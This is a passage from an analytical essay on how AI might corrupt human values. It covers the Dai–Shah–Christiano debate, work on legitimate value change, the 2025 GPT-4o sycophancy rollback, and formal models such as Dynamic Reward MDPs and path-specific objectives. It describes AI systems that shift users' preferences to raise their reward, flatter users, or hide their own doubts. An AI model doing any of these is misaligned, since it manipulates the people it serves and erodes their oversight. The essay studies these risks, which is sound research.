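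Dai was right that Christiano's wording leaves less room for realism, but an anti-realist can still consider the loss large. A mother who learned that a drug would make her indifferent to her children would take little comfort in knowing that the indifference would be her own. By her present values, she might lose nearly everything she cares about. The wording is less adequate for people who don't mind how their values change. Under Christiano's description, they have nothing to lose, whereas a realist can say that they have lost almost everything without noticing.

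### Legitimate change

Another approach is to judge a change of values by how it came about, leaving open whether the new values are good. Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts on AI alignment, uses this approach to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate value change. She compares people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely to jazz and going to concerts until he learns to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same new value, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa.

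Ammann attributes the difference to how far people determine the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to leave or reconsider. A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps showing him videos about it. Ammann considers his case mixed. Nobody coerced him, but he didn't set out to learn anything, and the algorithm may have made it harder for him to step back.

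The forester's case looks more like Daniel's. She raised the question herself, and she could have stopped or asked someone else. But the AI chose which arguments to show her. Shah noticed this problem in a case where an AI tells someone only true things and the person comes to share a value the AI already has. Nobody can take in all the relevant information, so the AI must have selected some of it. The forester's case comes closer to Finley's the longer she relied on what the AI selected.

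One possible test is whether the AI could equally well have persuaded her of the opposite. Carlsmith, who credits the researcher Carl Shulman for discussion of this idea, says that persuasion looks less legitimate if it would have worked whatever its content. He also sees limits to the test, since people grow attached to their home towns in much this way and would have loved a different town had they grown up there. Some harmful ideas may also take hold because of their content.

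Free choice also doesn't always protect people's values from corruption. A commenter on Ammann's work described an offer of a million dollars to take a pill that makes a person slightly more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the person more willing to take the next, so a series of free choices can lead to a result they would have refused at the start.

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) gives a more everyday account of how people can freely accept a change that harms them. In value capture, someone with rich or still-developing values meets an explicit, usually simplified version of them and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own life. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe who skip the opera and cancel dinners with friends because they haven't reached the daily step goals on their Fitbits. In a podcast interview quoted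 in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that the simplified version can come from a technology as well as an institution.

Nguyen includes cases where people knowingly let a metric shape their values, as many Fitbit buyers do for the motivation. He sees the harm in the values themselves, which people take "off the rack" when they could have tailored them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He flourished once he began looking for elegant climbs and moving with as much control as he could. Someone who sticks to the standard scale regardless of how it affects them never makes that adjustment. People can end up with ill-fitting values without anyone intending harm. Even a well-meaning charity needs measures that work the same way across many places, and such measures can't fit each person.

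The forester's case could involve value capture if the AI gave her a simple principle, such as "only people who already exist can be wronged", and she applied it unchanged to every decision. If she tested the principle against her experience and reworked it, her case would not meet Nguyen's definition, even if she reached the same conclusion.

Nguyen's doubts about appealing to autonomy complicate Ammann's emphasis on self-determination. He once tried to explain the harm of value capture as a violation of autonomy, but gave up that version of the argument after engaging with feminist philosophers who stress how much even autonomous people owe to their relationships. He is now undecided whether a better version would work. Ammann presents her own account as a starting point and hopes to test it on cases from parenting and education.

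Some captured values are hard to detect from outside. Nguyen describes an academic who still sincerely says that he cares about truth but has come to judge his own papers by how often others cite them. Asking him what he values would not reveal that his work now serves a different goal.

Legitimacy doesn't measure how much value people lose, which is its main weakness for Dai's comparison. Humanity could stop caring about its future through centuries of free, well-informed discussion, and by this standard nothing would have gone wrong. Conversely, Ammann accepts that her standard would generally forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful. Deciding whether a change is an existential catastrophe therefore requires a second standard for judging the outcome.

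### Protection and moral progress

An AI that protected people's present values too strictly could also do great harm. Christiano suggested that people living now benefited from past changes in values and so may have reason to accept normal changes in the future. Anyone who wants to keep human values as they are would have to explain why their ancestors shouldn't have done the same.

The argument is weaker as a reason to trust future changes. People judge past changes by the values those changes gave them, and the forester could say just as sincerely that she had benefited from her winter with the AI. It is also unclear which changes are normal once AI is everywhere. A commenter on Dai's problem pointed out that in a society of people and AI systems, it will become harder to work out what people would have valued without the AI.

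Ammann argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) takes the same position. One of Ammann's reasons, which comes from John Stuart Mill, is that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

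Ammann's examples of blocked change involve AI that does what people ask. A company uses an AI to screen job applications by its existing criteria. A human recruiter might meet an unusual candidate and realize that the company had been looking for the wrong qualities, but the AI filters that candidate out. George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby, and it chooses one to suit the values he already has. He likes it, but he misses the chance to discover a new way of living that he would have come to value. Ammann worries that as AI spreads through more areas of life, people will have fewer chances to find out that their values were incomplete.

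How much this matters depends on how wrong people's present values are. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024), a paper on what values AI should serve, examines one of the main arguments for large revisions to human values. It adapts a thought experiment about a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave them a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to morality. Natural selection shaped many human values because they helped people survive and reproduce, and would have done so whether or not those values were correct.

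Some versions of the argument challenge all moral values, and others challenge only some. Dale and Saad cite the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. If they are right, the forester's original concern for future generations was probably better justified than the self-interest that replaced it. Many people who care little about distant strangers would also need to change their values a great deal to correct them, and an AI that protected their current values would prevent that correction.

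Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial", and they don't assume that any of them succeeds. An argument can matter just by making people less confident in their values. Anti-realism doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Suppose that moral facts are whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. If someone would give up their belief that wasting food is always wrong after learning how evolution produced it, then the belief is false by this anti-realist standard.

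Following debunking arguments too readily is also dangerous. Dale and Saad describe an AI that learns to reject prejudice against other species because the prejudice comes from tribal instincts. The AI might then, for the same reason, reject the belief that friends and family are especially important, even if that belief is justified. Dale and Saad conclude that AI systems should err towards changing their values too little. A bad response to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful and otherwise safe AI dangerous, while a sound one won't make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes as long as none destroys that future.

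Dale and Saad want AI systems that resist being argued out of their values but remain open to correction by human overseers. They propose a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks that would act only when most or all of its members agreed, so that a persuasive but mistaken argument would usually lead to inaction. They acknowledge that this depends on temporary inaction being safer than action. Their recommendation concerns the values that guide an AI's behavior. The same reasoning favors caution about sudden changes in the values of the people an AI serves, but only if those people can still correct their mistakes later.

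That condition fails if an AI keeps human values from ever changing. If those values are badly wrong, people permanently lose the better future they could have reached by changing them. A moral realist could count this as an existential catastrophe, while someone who judges by present values would think the AI had done its job perfectly.

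## Whether a well-motivated AI would prevent the damage

Most people would be appalled to learn that an AI was about to damage their values, so an AI that is trying to do what people want, unlike one with bad goals, has a reason to protect those values. Shah made this argument in his exchange with Dai, and it is the strongest one against treating the two risks as comparable.

### The argument from self-correction

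Shah thought it was probably easy to get a well-motivated AI to realize that it should help people understand their values and take no irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. The AI could do this without knowing what people ultimately value, as long as it saw that they hadn't worked it out yet.

He also expected a capable AI to learn from past mistakes. It could easily find out that power corrupts, that people have disliked the results, and that many resent products that exploit their weaknesses. An AI that knew this would at least be unsure about offering people more power or more products of that kind. The widower's AI companion, for example, might notice that he no longer returns his friends' calls and ask whether he is happy about that.

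If Shah is right, Dai's comparison is much weaker. With one route to corruption and a 50% chance at each of four steps, the risk from corruption was 5%, against 20% from bad goals. If good motives make the AI only 10% likely to fail to prevent the damage, instead of 50%, the risk from corruption falls to 1%.

Shah was less hopeful about defending people against manipulation by other AIs, because this takes great competence and would be needed before the AI had acquired it. He saw essentially no hope that narrow AI systems, which handle only a limited range of tasks, would avoid these problems in general. He also thought it fairly easy for an AI to judge whether people would welcome a given change, but much harder to predict how a new technology will change people. He said only that AI might make such predictions better than people have.

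Dai agreed that the AI would easily see that it should help, "but actually helping seems much harder". An AI could learn which past technologies changed people for the worse. But it would have to apply what it learned to technologies unlike any of those, so its predictions could fail for the same reason human judgments do.

### What "irreversible" means

Shah's argument relies on caution to keep people safe until the AI knows enough to help. Dai doubted that the AI could tell which actions to avoid. Strictly speaking, every action is irreversible, even eating an apple. People call an action reversible when they can undo its effect on the things they care about, so an AI that doesn't know what they care about can't tell which actions are reversible in that sense.

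The rule can work when the AI is only slightly unsure what matters. The AI can consider each plausible set of values and avoid whatever any of them treats as an irreversible disaster. But if it has very little idea what matters, almost any action could be a disaster by some plausible standard.

Dai's example was negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is only about reducing suffering. Suppose a woman inherits a fortune and tells her AI to do nothing irreversible with it until she has settled her moral views, so the AI leaves the money in the bank. If she ends up a negative utilitarian, she may decide that she should have spent everything immediately on stopping the technological progress that leads to space colonization, because colonies could spread suffering across the galaxy. She can't undo the delay. If she instead ends up wanting as many happy people as possible, spending the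 money that way would have been disastrous. Both spending the money and saving it may do permanent harm by one of the standards she might adopt.

Shah replied that he had meant something less demanding, that the AI should mostly continue the status quo and get approval before doing anything people would find crazy. Most employees manage this without a complete theory of the company's interests, because they know roughly which decisions need their manager's consent.

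Another participant, TurnTrout, defended a technical version of the same idea, which penalizes an AI for actions that change how well it could achieve a range of other goals. TurnTrout reported unpublished experiments in which this produced the desired behavior even when those goals were random or very simple, so the AI wouldn't need to know people's real values. The method would probably fail to prevent some complex losses of value, but TurnTrout thought these mostly negligible because they would come from carrying on as before or from something mild.

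These replies are convincing for dramatic cases. Shah described an AI that isn't sure whether someone wants to explore space, guesses that they would rather stay on Earth, and irreversibly commits them to it, when any sensible employee would have asked first. But little in Dai's account of corruption is like that. An assistant provides absorbing games, charity recommendations and answers to ethical questions every day without needing special permission. Continuing the status quo is also poor protection if the status quo is changing people's values.

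### Asking the people it serves

Dai thought that an AI unsure of what people want could do harm by asking them. He compared the human to a badly designed AI with "spaghetti code" that is confused about its own values and has passed safety tests only on a narrow range of inputs. If a much more powerful AI asked such a person about arbitrary plans, it might get a wrong answer, or might corrupt the person by asking. It would have to find smaller questions that the person can handle safely, and then infer from the answers what the person would say about the whole plan, which takes skill that good motives don't supply.

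Shah accepted that the problem would be hard if people had to judge every possible action correctly. He imagined that people would let AI systems do more only gradually, stay risk-averse, and deliberate at length before approving anything with large effects. He also hoped that highly trained supervisors could teach AI systems to consider whether people are ready for a technology before providing it.

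Dai asked whether these supervisors would have to stop everyone else from running an AI without the same training. Such power could corrupt the supervisors, and he thought it would be hard to devise training that reliably prevents this. Cautious AIs might also lose out to less cautious competitors. Shah agreed that this would make the problem harder.

### People who don't want protection

Much of Shah's optimism depended on what the AI's operators want. He and Dai discussed this in terms of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how to make progress on them. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would be good enough if its operators agreed that metaphilosophy is hard and needs solving. People who no longer had to worry about food, shelter or disease could deliberate for a long time, and the AI could raise arguments they had missed. If the operators didn't agree, he was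 very pessimistic that the AI would help, because an AI that learns its goals from them would probably learn that metaphilosophy doesn't need solving.

Christiano thought that "most people just don't care about averting drift at all" and aren't inclined to think about how their preferences change. He concluded that research into preventing drift would do less good, since few people would use it. But Dai thought that if users don't care much how their values change, AI designers can have more influence over the change, and that it would be easier to convince a relatively small number of designers than all their potential users.

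An AI that protected such users could still be doing what they want in Christiano's idealized sense. He pointed out that, in ordinary English, someone trying to help a person get what they want makes a mistake if they miss a consideration that would completely change that person's mind. An assistant that arranged the widower's evenings for a year and never mentioned his friends might have made this mistake. But to avoid it, the assistant has to work out what the widower would want if he thought about it properly, and that takes the kind of judgment Dai feared AI would lack.

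Shah doubted that technical research could add much here, because a well-motivated AI would already adopt any safeguard its operator would want on reflection. For any other safeguard, it is unclear where the AI would get its instructions or why the operator would use it. This argument leaves out an AI that has the right motive but lacks the ability. Dai suggested building AI that helps with philosophical questions at least as well as with technical ones. A user could then ask it whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether a moving argument was sound or just manipulative.

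For the rest, Shah was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate. Dai asked why the same optimism didn't make work on AI motivation less urgent, since people could also agree to delay AI until they had solved that problem. Shah answered that it is easier to make rules about something new than to stop something already under way, and easier to bind one's future self than one's present self. Dai replied that AI had once been new too, and asked whether people at that time should have expected humanity to agree not to develop it.

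### Reflection in isolation

Christiano thought that people who care about preventing drift already had a reasonable way to do so, provided that their AI is aligned. They could shield their developing values from the pressures that would distort them. In the extreme version, a human "in a box somewhere (or maybe in cold storage)" reflects and matures on their own schedule, then takes control of their resources when they are ready.

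His later essay on decoupling deliberation from competition extends the idea to whole societies. People deliberate when they think about what they want, learn from each other and settle disagreements. They compete when they race to make money, win elections or fight wars, and this pushes them towards whatever views help them win. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could stop competing until they have finished deliberating, but they would have to halt even economic development that might put one of them ahead. Christiano would rather have their AIs compete on their behalf and keep them safe. Alice and Bob can then take their time deciding what they want before telling their AIs how to use whatever the AIs have gained for them.

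He imagined that people who live this way would change slowly and recognizably, raise one generation after another, and avoid technologies they can't yet understand. Misaligned AI would ruin the plan, because the AI Alice relied on to compete with Bob would also compete with her.

The plan is weakest when Alice and Bob need to talk. They can learn from each other only by being open to influence, which gives each of them a chance to manipulate the other and a motive to become smarter first. Christiano credited Dai with raising many of these issues, and did not think aligning AI with its users' intentions would solve them. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other and might find it hard to trust each other when they met again. One commenter feared that small, trusting communities could still deliberate but could no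 longer share their insights with a suspicious world.

Isolation can also deprive people of experiences that would improve their judgment. Shah gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until some people offered to waterboard him. He tried it and quickly changed his mind. Shah was discussing a related proposal, in which an AI predicts what idealized people would conclude in a safe environment, but the difficulty applies to real seclusion too. Christiano answered that the idealized people could choose any experience they expected to improve their views, and Dai added that they could wait until they knew how to have it safely. These answers work less well for lessons people don't know they need. Hitchens must already have known that waterboarding was very unpleasant, and he may have thought he knew enough to judge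 it.

Christiano also worried that AI could weaken the competition that now weeds out some bad thinking. A community that is constantly wrong about the world tends to lose ground to people with more accurate views. If an AI protects the community's wealth regardless, the community can devote enormous resources to a project that makes no sense.

Dai suspected that few people, if any, know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. People adopt beliefs partly to signal something about themselves, as they do with clothes, so standards of reasoning might drift at random like fashions. Christiano saw little empirical support for widespread, permanent decline. Dai said he wasn't claiming direct evidence that the decline would be permanent, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. If he is right about the drift, people's reasoning could get worse even if they were perfectly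 isolated from others' bad influence.

### Warnings and counterarguments

A less drastic safeguard would let people keep hearing arguments but have an AI warn them about suspicious ones. Suppose someone sends the doctor on the ethics committee a brilliant letter about patients with dementia. As Shah imagined it, the doctor's AI could tell her that the letter looked one-sided and offer the counterarguments it left out. Or it could tell her that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wanted to read this one.

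Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to distinguish philosophy written to persuade from sound philosophy that happens to be persuasive. He also worried that the warning would appear every time, because bad counterarguments can persuade people too, so the AI could nearly always find a persuasive reply that the letter had omitted.

A warning that always appears carries no information. Suppose one letter in ten is misleading, and the AI flags 99% of the misleading letters and 95% of the honest ones. A flagged letter has a 10.4% chance of being misleading, barely above the 10% chance for any letter. If the AI flagged only 20% of the honest letters, the chance would rise to about 35%, and the doctor would have good reason to take care.

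Reading the counterarguments may not be safe either. If the AI looks for the reply she will find most convincing, it searches for weaknesses in her judgment just as a manipulative letter writer would. Dai thought her friends might become afraid to send her any argument, in case her AI talked her into the opposite conclusion.

Shah conceded that the user is "hosed" if the AI knows of no counterarguments and is itself persuaded by the letter, though he saw no reason to expect this. But something close to this happened when the doctor's own AI gave her a ten-step argument containing a mistake that neither of them noticed. A deliberate search for objections might have exposed the mistake, so Shah's idea could still help. How much it would help depends on whether sound objections are easier to find, or more convincing, than unsound ones.

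### Whether philosophy can keep up

All these safeguards require good philosophical judgment when people need it. Dai feared that AI would speed up technology more than this kind of judgment. Suppose a society invents ten technologies a decade that could distort its values, and learns to handle ten. If AI makes invention ten times faster and understanding three times faster, the society will invent 100 such technologies in a decade and learn to handle 30. The other 70 leave it in more danger than it would have been in without AI, even though it is also wiser.

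Dai thought that technology that made humans smarter would be less of a problem than AI, because it would probably speed up all kinds of thinking about equally. With AI, developers can check answers in mathematics or programming and reward the correct ones, and they have strong economic reasons to. Philosophy lacks such checks, and the direct economic incentives to automate it are weaker. One writer who took up Dai's concern imagined humanity with the science and technology of 1960 and the philosophy of 1460.

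Christiano accepted that AI might be relatively bad at philosophy. If so, he thought one of the most promising responses was to improve AI's philosophical ability through factored cognition, which breaks a hard question into many small ones, or through debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a detailed optimistic case in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought. The post estimates a chance of about 60% that people could, at least in principle, create AIs that answer the major moral questions correctly, but it doesn't predict when. Philosophy needs few physical experiments, so progress might be quick. Humans acquired some philosophical knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence, even though evolution didn't select for it, and the same could happen with AI.

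Bentham's Bulldog also describes ways to improve the odds. Human philosophers could grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning until the AIs became slightly better than their graders, and those AIs could then grade the next generation. This relies on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. On a Forethought podcast, the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that such self-evaluation would work well enough. A second plan, from Carl Shulman, is to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with checkable answers, and trust that one on the rest. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this could fail if moral questions require different methods, or the right starting intuitions.

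Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' philosophical answers as better than those of most undergraduates and somewhat worse than those of doctoral students. This is one writer's impression, and more systematic evidence is hard to interpret. The review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) concludes that language models can convincingly imitate philosophical reasoning, particularly for readers who aren't specialists. This is as worrying as it is reassuring, because the doctor isn't a specialist and a convincing imitation could mislead her.

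*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of whether models understand legal philosophies and can apply them in legal reasoning. Judges with different philosophies can reach different judgments from the same statutes and precedents. A model could therefore apply each philosophy perfectly and still not help decide which one is right, and protecting people's values may depend on answering questions like that.

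Dai has become less hopeful about AI doing this work. In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* (2025), he argued that training an AI to be aligned may make it a worse philosopher. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about the question. Some possible answers imply that serving humans could be wrong. For instance, if objective moral truths exist, an AI should perhaps follow them when they conflict with what its users want. Training that rewards firm loyalty to users would discourage the AI from taking such possibilities seriously. It might come to deny that moral truths exist, claim to be uncertain but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, or hide its doubts.

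This directly challenges the self-correction argument, because it suggests that training an AI to have good motives could weaken the judgment it needs to act on them. But Dai supported it by reasoning alone, and he was unsure how much it should change his views. One commenter suggested that some systems could do philosophical research with no sense of themselves as agents, while others used the results on people's behalf or simply followed instructions. The commenter didn't know whether the conflict would reappear then. Another wondered why alignment should require certainty, since an aligned AI could presumably acknowledge moral uncertainty.

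Even if the problem can be solved, there may not be enough time to solve it. Dai wrote in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running collection of brief posts, that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades or more, judging by comparable fields. Another commenter gave a 30% or 40% chance that, without special effort by its developers, a superintelligent AI aligned with its users' intentions would be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing an existential catastrophe through philosophical mistakes.

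Few people seem to be making that special effort. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai wrote that one person he had asked about the problem had an unpublished solution they were fairly sure would work, but was too busy to discuss it. Another thought the problem important and neglected but felt better suited to other work. Dai's list *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) includes the AI advisers of future policymakers among the audiences who may still need such problems explained. That is in tension with the hope, which Dai himself had once granted, that a well-motivated AI would see the danger unaided.

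### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have begun to write some of these protections into the documents that guide their models' behavior. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. It also tells Claude to encourage independent thinking and to accept only reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the widower might well object to his dependence if he thought about it.

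OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selectively leaving out viewpoints. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages behavior likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

Written rules are weak evidence of behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that it had given weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. No bad intention was necessary, because training rewarded the model for what users liked even though the company had a sensible rule. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that training may not produce the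 character the document describes.

Even an AI that fully complied with both documents could still do damage through honest error, because the documents are better suited to preventing manipulation. For example, the AI that gave the doctor its ten-step argument had no agenda, hid nothing and would willingly have explained what it was doing.

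## Formal models of AI that changes preferences

The AI that advised the doctor did harm by missing a mistake. Formal models of decision-making suggest that an AI could also change what people care about without making any mistake, by correctly predicting the effects of its actions and pursuing exactly the objective its designers gave it.

### The assumption of fixed preferences

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to the AI, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward. When the AI serves a person, the reward function stands for that person's preferences and never changes. A fixed reward function is convenient because it puts every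 plan on one scale.

If an AI's actions can change a person's preferences, those preferences no longer provide a fixed scale for comparing outcomes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

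To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which adds a set of cognitive states, Θ, to an ordinary MDP. A cognitive state θ includes everything that affects the person's judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so the AI can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world.

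Each reward function covers every possible step, including those taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober man has views about what a bartender should serve him when he is drunk, and he may disagree once he is drunk. If no policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous". Knowing everything the person would want in each state doesn't settle which of those wants should count.

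Treating the person's cognitive state as part of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, does not avoid the problem. The modeler still has to decide whose judgment sets the reward at each step, and the obvious choice, the person's judgment at the time, is one of the answers in dispute.

### A year of books or videos

Suppose an AI decides each month for a year whether to give a woman books or a video feed. At first she rates a month of books 2 and a month of the feed 1. One month of the feed permanently changes her ratings to 5 for the feed and 0 for books. The AI knows this in advance.

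| Ratings used | Twelve months of books | Twelve months of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings at the time | 24 | 56 |
| Her original ratings | 24 | 12 |
| Her changed ratings | 0 | 60 |

The 56 points are 1 for the first month and 5 for each of the other eleven. No mixture of books and videos beats the better of the two plans by any of these standards.

An AI that maximizes the ratings she gives at the time will choose the feed because it changes her tastes. If her tastes had stayed the same, the feed would have earned only 12. Yet the AI doesn't have to deceive her, and after the first month she always gets what she would ask for.

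The result depends on the ratings and on how far ahead the AI plans. If her changed rating of the feed were 2 instead of 5, the feed would score 23 and the AI would stay with books. With the original ratings, books score 2 and the feed 1 over one month, but over two months books score 4 and the feed 6. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings with one predictable, irreversible change in the person. If the average rating after the change can be higher than the best possible average without it, an AI that maximizes the ratings the person gives at each moment will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead for the later gains to outweigh any initial loss.

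Adding up the ratings also assumes that a 5 from the changed woman means as much as a 5 from the original one. Carroll and colleagues point out that such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves are contested. The feed may simply have made her a more generous rater. She also could not reliably protect herself by objecting more strongly at the start. To make books win, she would have to rate her first month of the feed below −31. If she exaggerated, her changed self could exaggerate in reply, with no natural limit.

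### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when preferences change. The last column below shows how each one applies to the woman's year, assuming she would keep reading books if the AI did nothing.

| Objective | How it scores a plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's judgment at the time | Feed |
| Final reward | Every step by the person's judgment at the end | Feed |
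| Initial reward | Every step by the person's judgment at the start | Books |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the judgment the person would have had by then without the AI | Books |
| Constrained real-time reward | Like real-time reward, but allowing only plans that leave the person's judgment to develop as it would without the AI | Books |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by the person's present judgment | Books |
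| Privileged reward | Every step by one judgment that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Only plans that every reachable cognitive state rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that no other such plan improves on for one state without being worse for another | Books |

Five of the eight keep her reading, but they don't protect people in general. Initial reward protects whatever preferences the person has when the AI first learns them. If the woman starts using the AI after a month of the feed, it will keep her on the feed all year, even if she later tires of it. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking her again from time to time may not help, because the feed can keep her answers the same.

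Initial reward can also lead an AI to change the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI could motivate him to, and once he is a poet, he will hate it. An AI that goes by his initial judgment will turn him into a poet and keep him at it, without counting his later misery. Natural shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone.

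Myopic reward fails when something pleases people now but harms them later. In another of the examples, clickbait gets a better immediate response than news but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. An AI that looks only one step ahead serves clickbait to a user who still trusts it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. But a longer horizon also gives slower kinds of influence time to increase reward. A recommender that stops serving clickbait because it plans further ahead may learn to get more engagement by making people addicted.

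Final reward gives the AI even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because early objections don't affect the reward. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when the answer may already have flattered or misled them. They compare real-time reward to how recommender systems learn to maximize clicks over time. Both comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions.

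The two objectives designed to rule out unwanted influence tend to make the AI too cautious. Under constrained real-time reward, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of the examples. An AI that does nothing would be a poor tutor or therapist, because those jobs involve changing people. ParetoUD allows a change if every version of the person is at least as well off by that version's own judgment, but when the versions disagree strongly, it may also leave the AI unable to do anything.

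ParetoUD depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. In the table above, any month of the feed lowers the woman's total under her original ratings, so the AI may supply only books. Suppose she would have neither books nor videos without the AI, and would rate such a month 0 both before and after the change. Then a year of books and a year of the feed are each at least as good as a year with neither under both sets of ratings, so ParetoUD allows either.

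The examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues describe them as "proofs of existence" that each objective can fail. The examples also assume that the AI already knows what the person would want in every cognitive state and how its actions would change the person. Since the objectives can fail even with this knowledge, better information about people wouldn't settle which preferences to serve. But examples built on this assumption can't be used to estimate how often real systems change people's preferences, or by how much.

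### Which of these AIs is well-motivated

Christiano's definition depends on what the person wants, but the woman wants books in January and would want the feed by March. An AI that follows any row of the first table is trying to give her something she wants at some point, and the definition doesn't specify which point matters.

An AI could be well-motivated without going by her original ratings. The same numbers could apply to a woman who prefers television to practicing the guitar, until a month of practice makes her love the guitar and find television dull. An AI that never suggested the guitar, because she originally preferred television, would serve her poorly.

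Carroll and colleagues make this point with two parallel cases. Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, but if his AI shows him conspiracy theories, he will come to believe them and want more. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does so anyway, she will feel energized and want it to keep nudging her. The rewards and the effects of the AI's actions are identical in the two cases, so a formula based only on these must treat Bob and Diana alike. Yet many people would side with the original Bob and the changed Diana, although some would say the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone.

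Christiano's idealized sense of "wants" helps a little, because under it an AI isn't well-motivated if it foresees that she would object on reflection to losing her love of books and causes the loss anyway to get higher ratings. Its designers may have been sincere when they told it to keep her as satisfied as possible all year. The example therefore shows more directly that well-meaning designers can build an AI that corrupts values than that a well-motivated AI would corrupt them. To count as well-motivated, the AI would have to mistakenly believe that her ratings were a good guide to what she wanted on reflection.

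An AI could ask her in January whether she minds becoming someone who no longer enjoys books. The DR-MDP has no direct way to include her answer, because its reward functions score the AI's actions and their results, but not a change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

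### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

Another approach lets the AI satisfy people's preferences but removes its reason to change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and deliberately interfering with it can easily do harm. A person's preferences are one of their main examples.

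The method starts with a diagram whose arrows show what causes what. An AI has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. To remove the incentive, the designers score each action as if the delicate thing had developed as it would have under some default action, so the AI gets no extra reward for changing it.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the new method scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes that have already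 happened.

When the woman's preferences are treated as the delicate part, the AI scores the feed as if she would continue to rate it 1, so it supplies books. If a friend gets her hooked on the feed, the AI starts from her new tastes and supplies the feed.

However, an AI can change people without having any incentive to. Suppose the woman had rated the feed 3 from the beginning. The AI would supply it for that reason alone, and she would still lose interest in books. Farquhar and colleagues recognize this problem. Their method makes an AI safe only if the delicate thing is "stable," meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already think for themselves while others try to pull them in many directions. But they also consider that the content a person finds most interesting, given their current views, might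 radicalize them.

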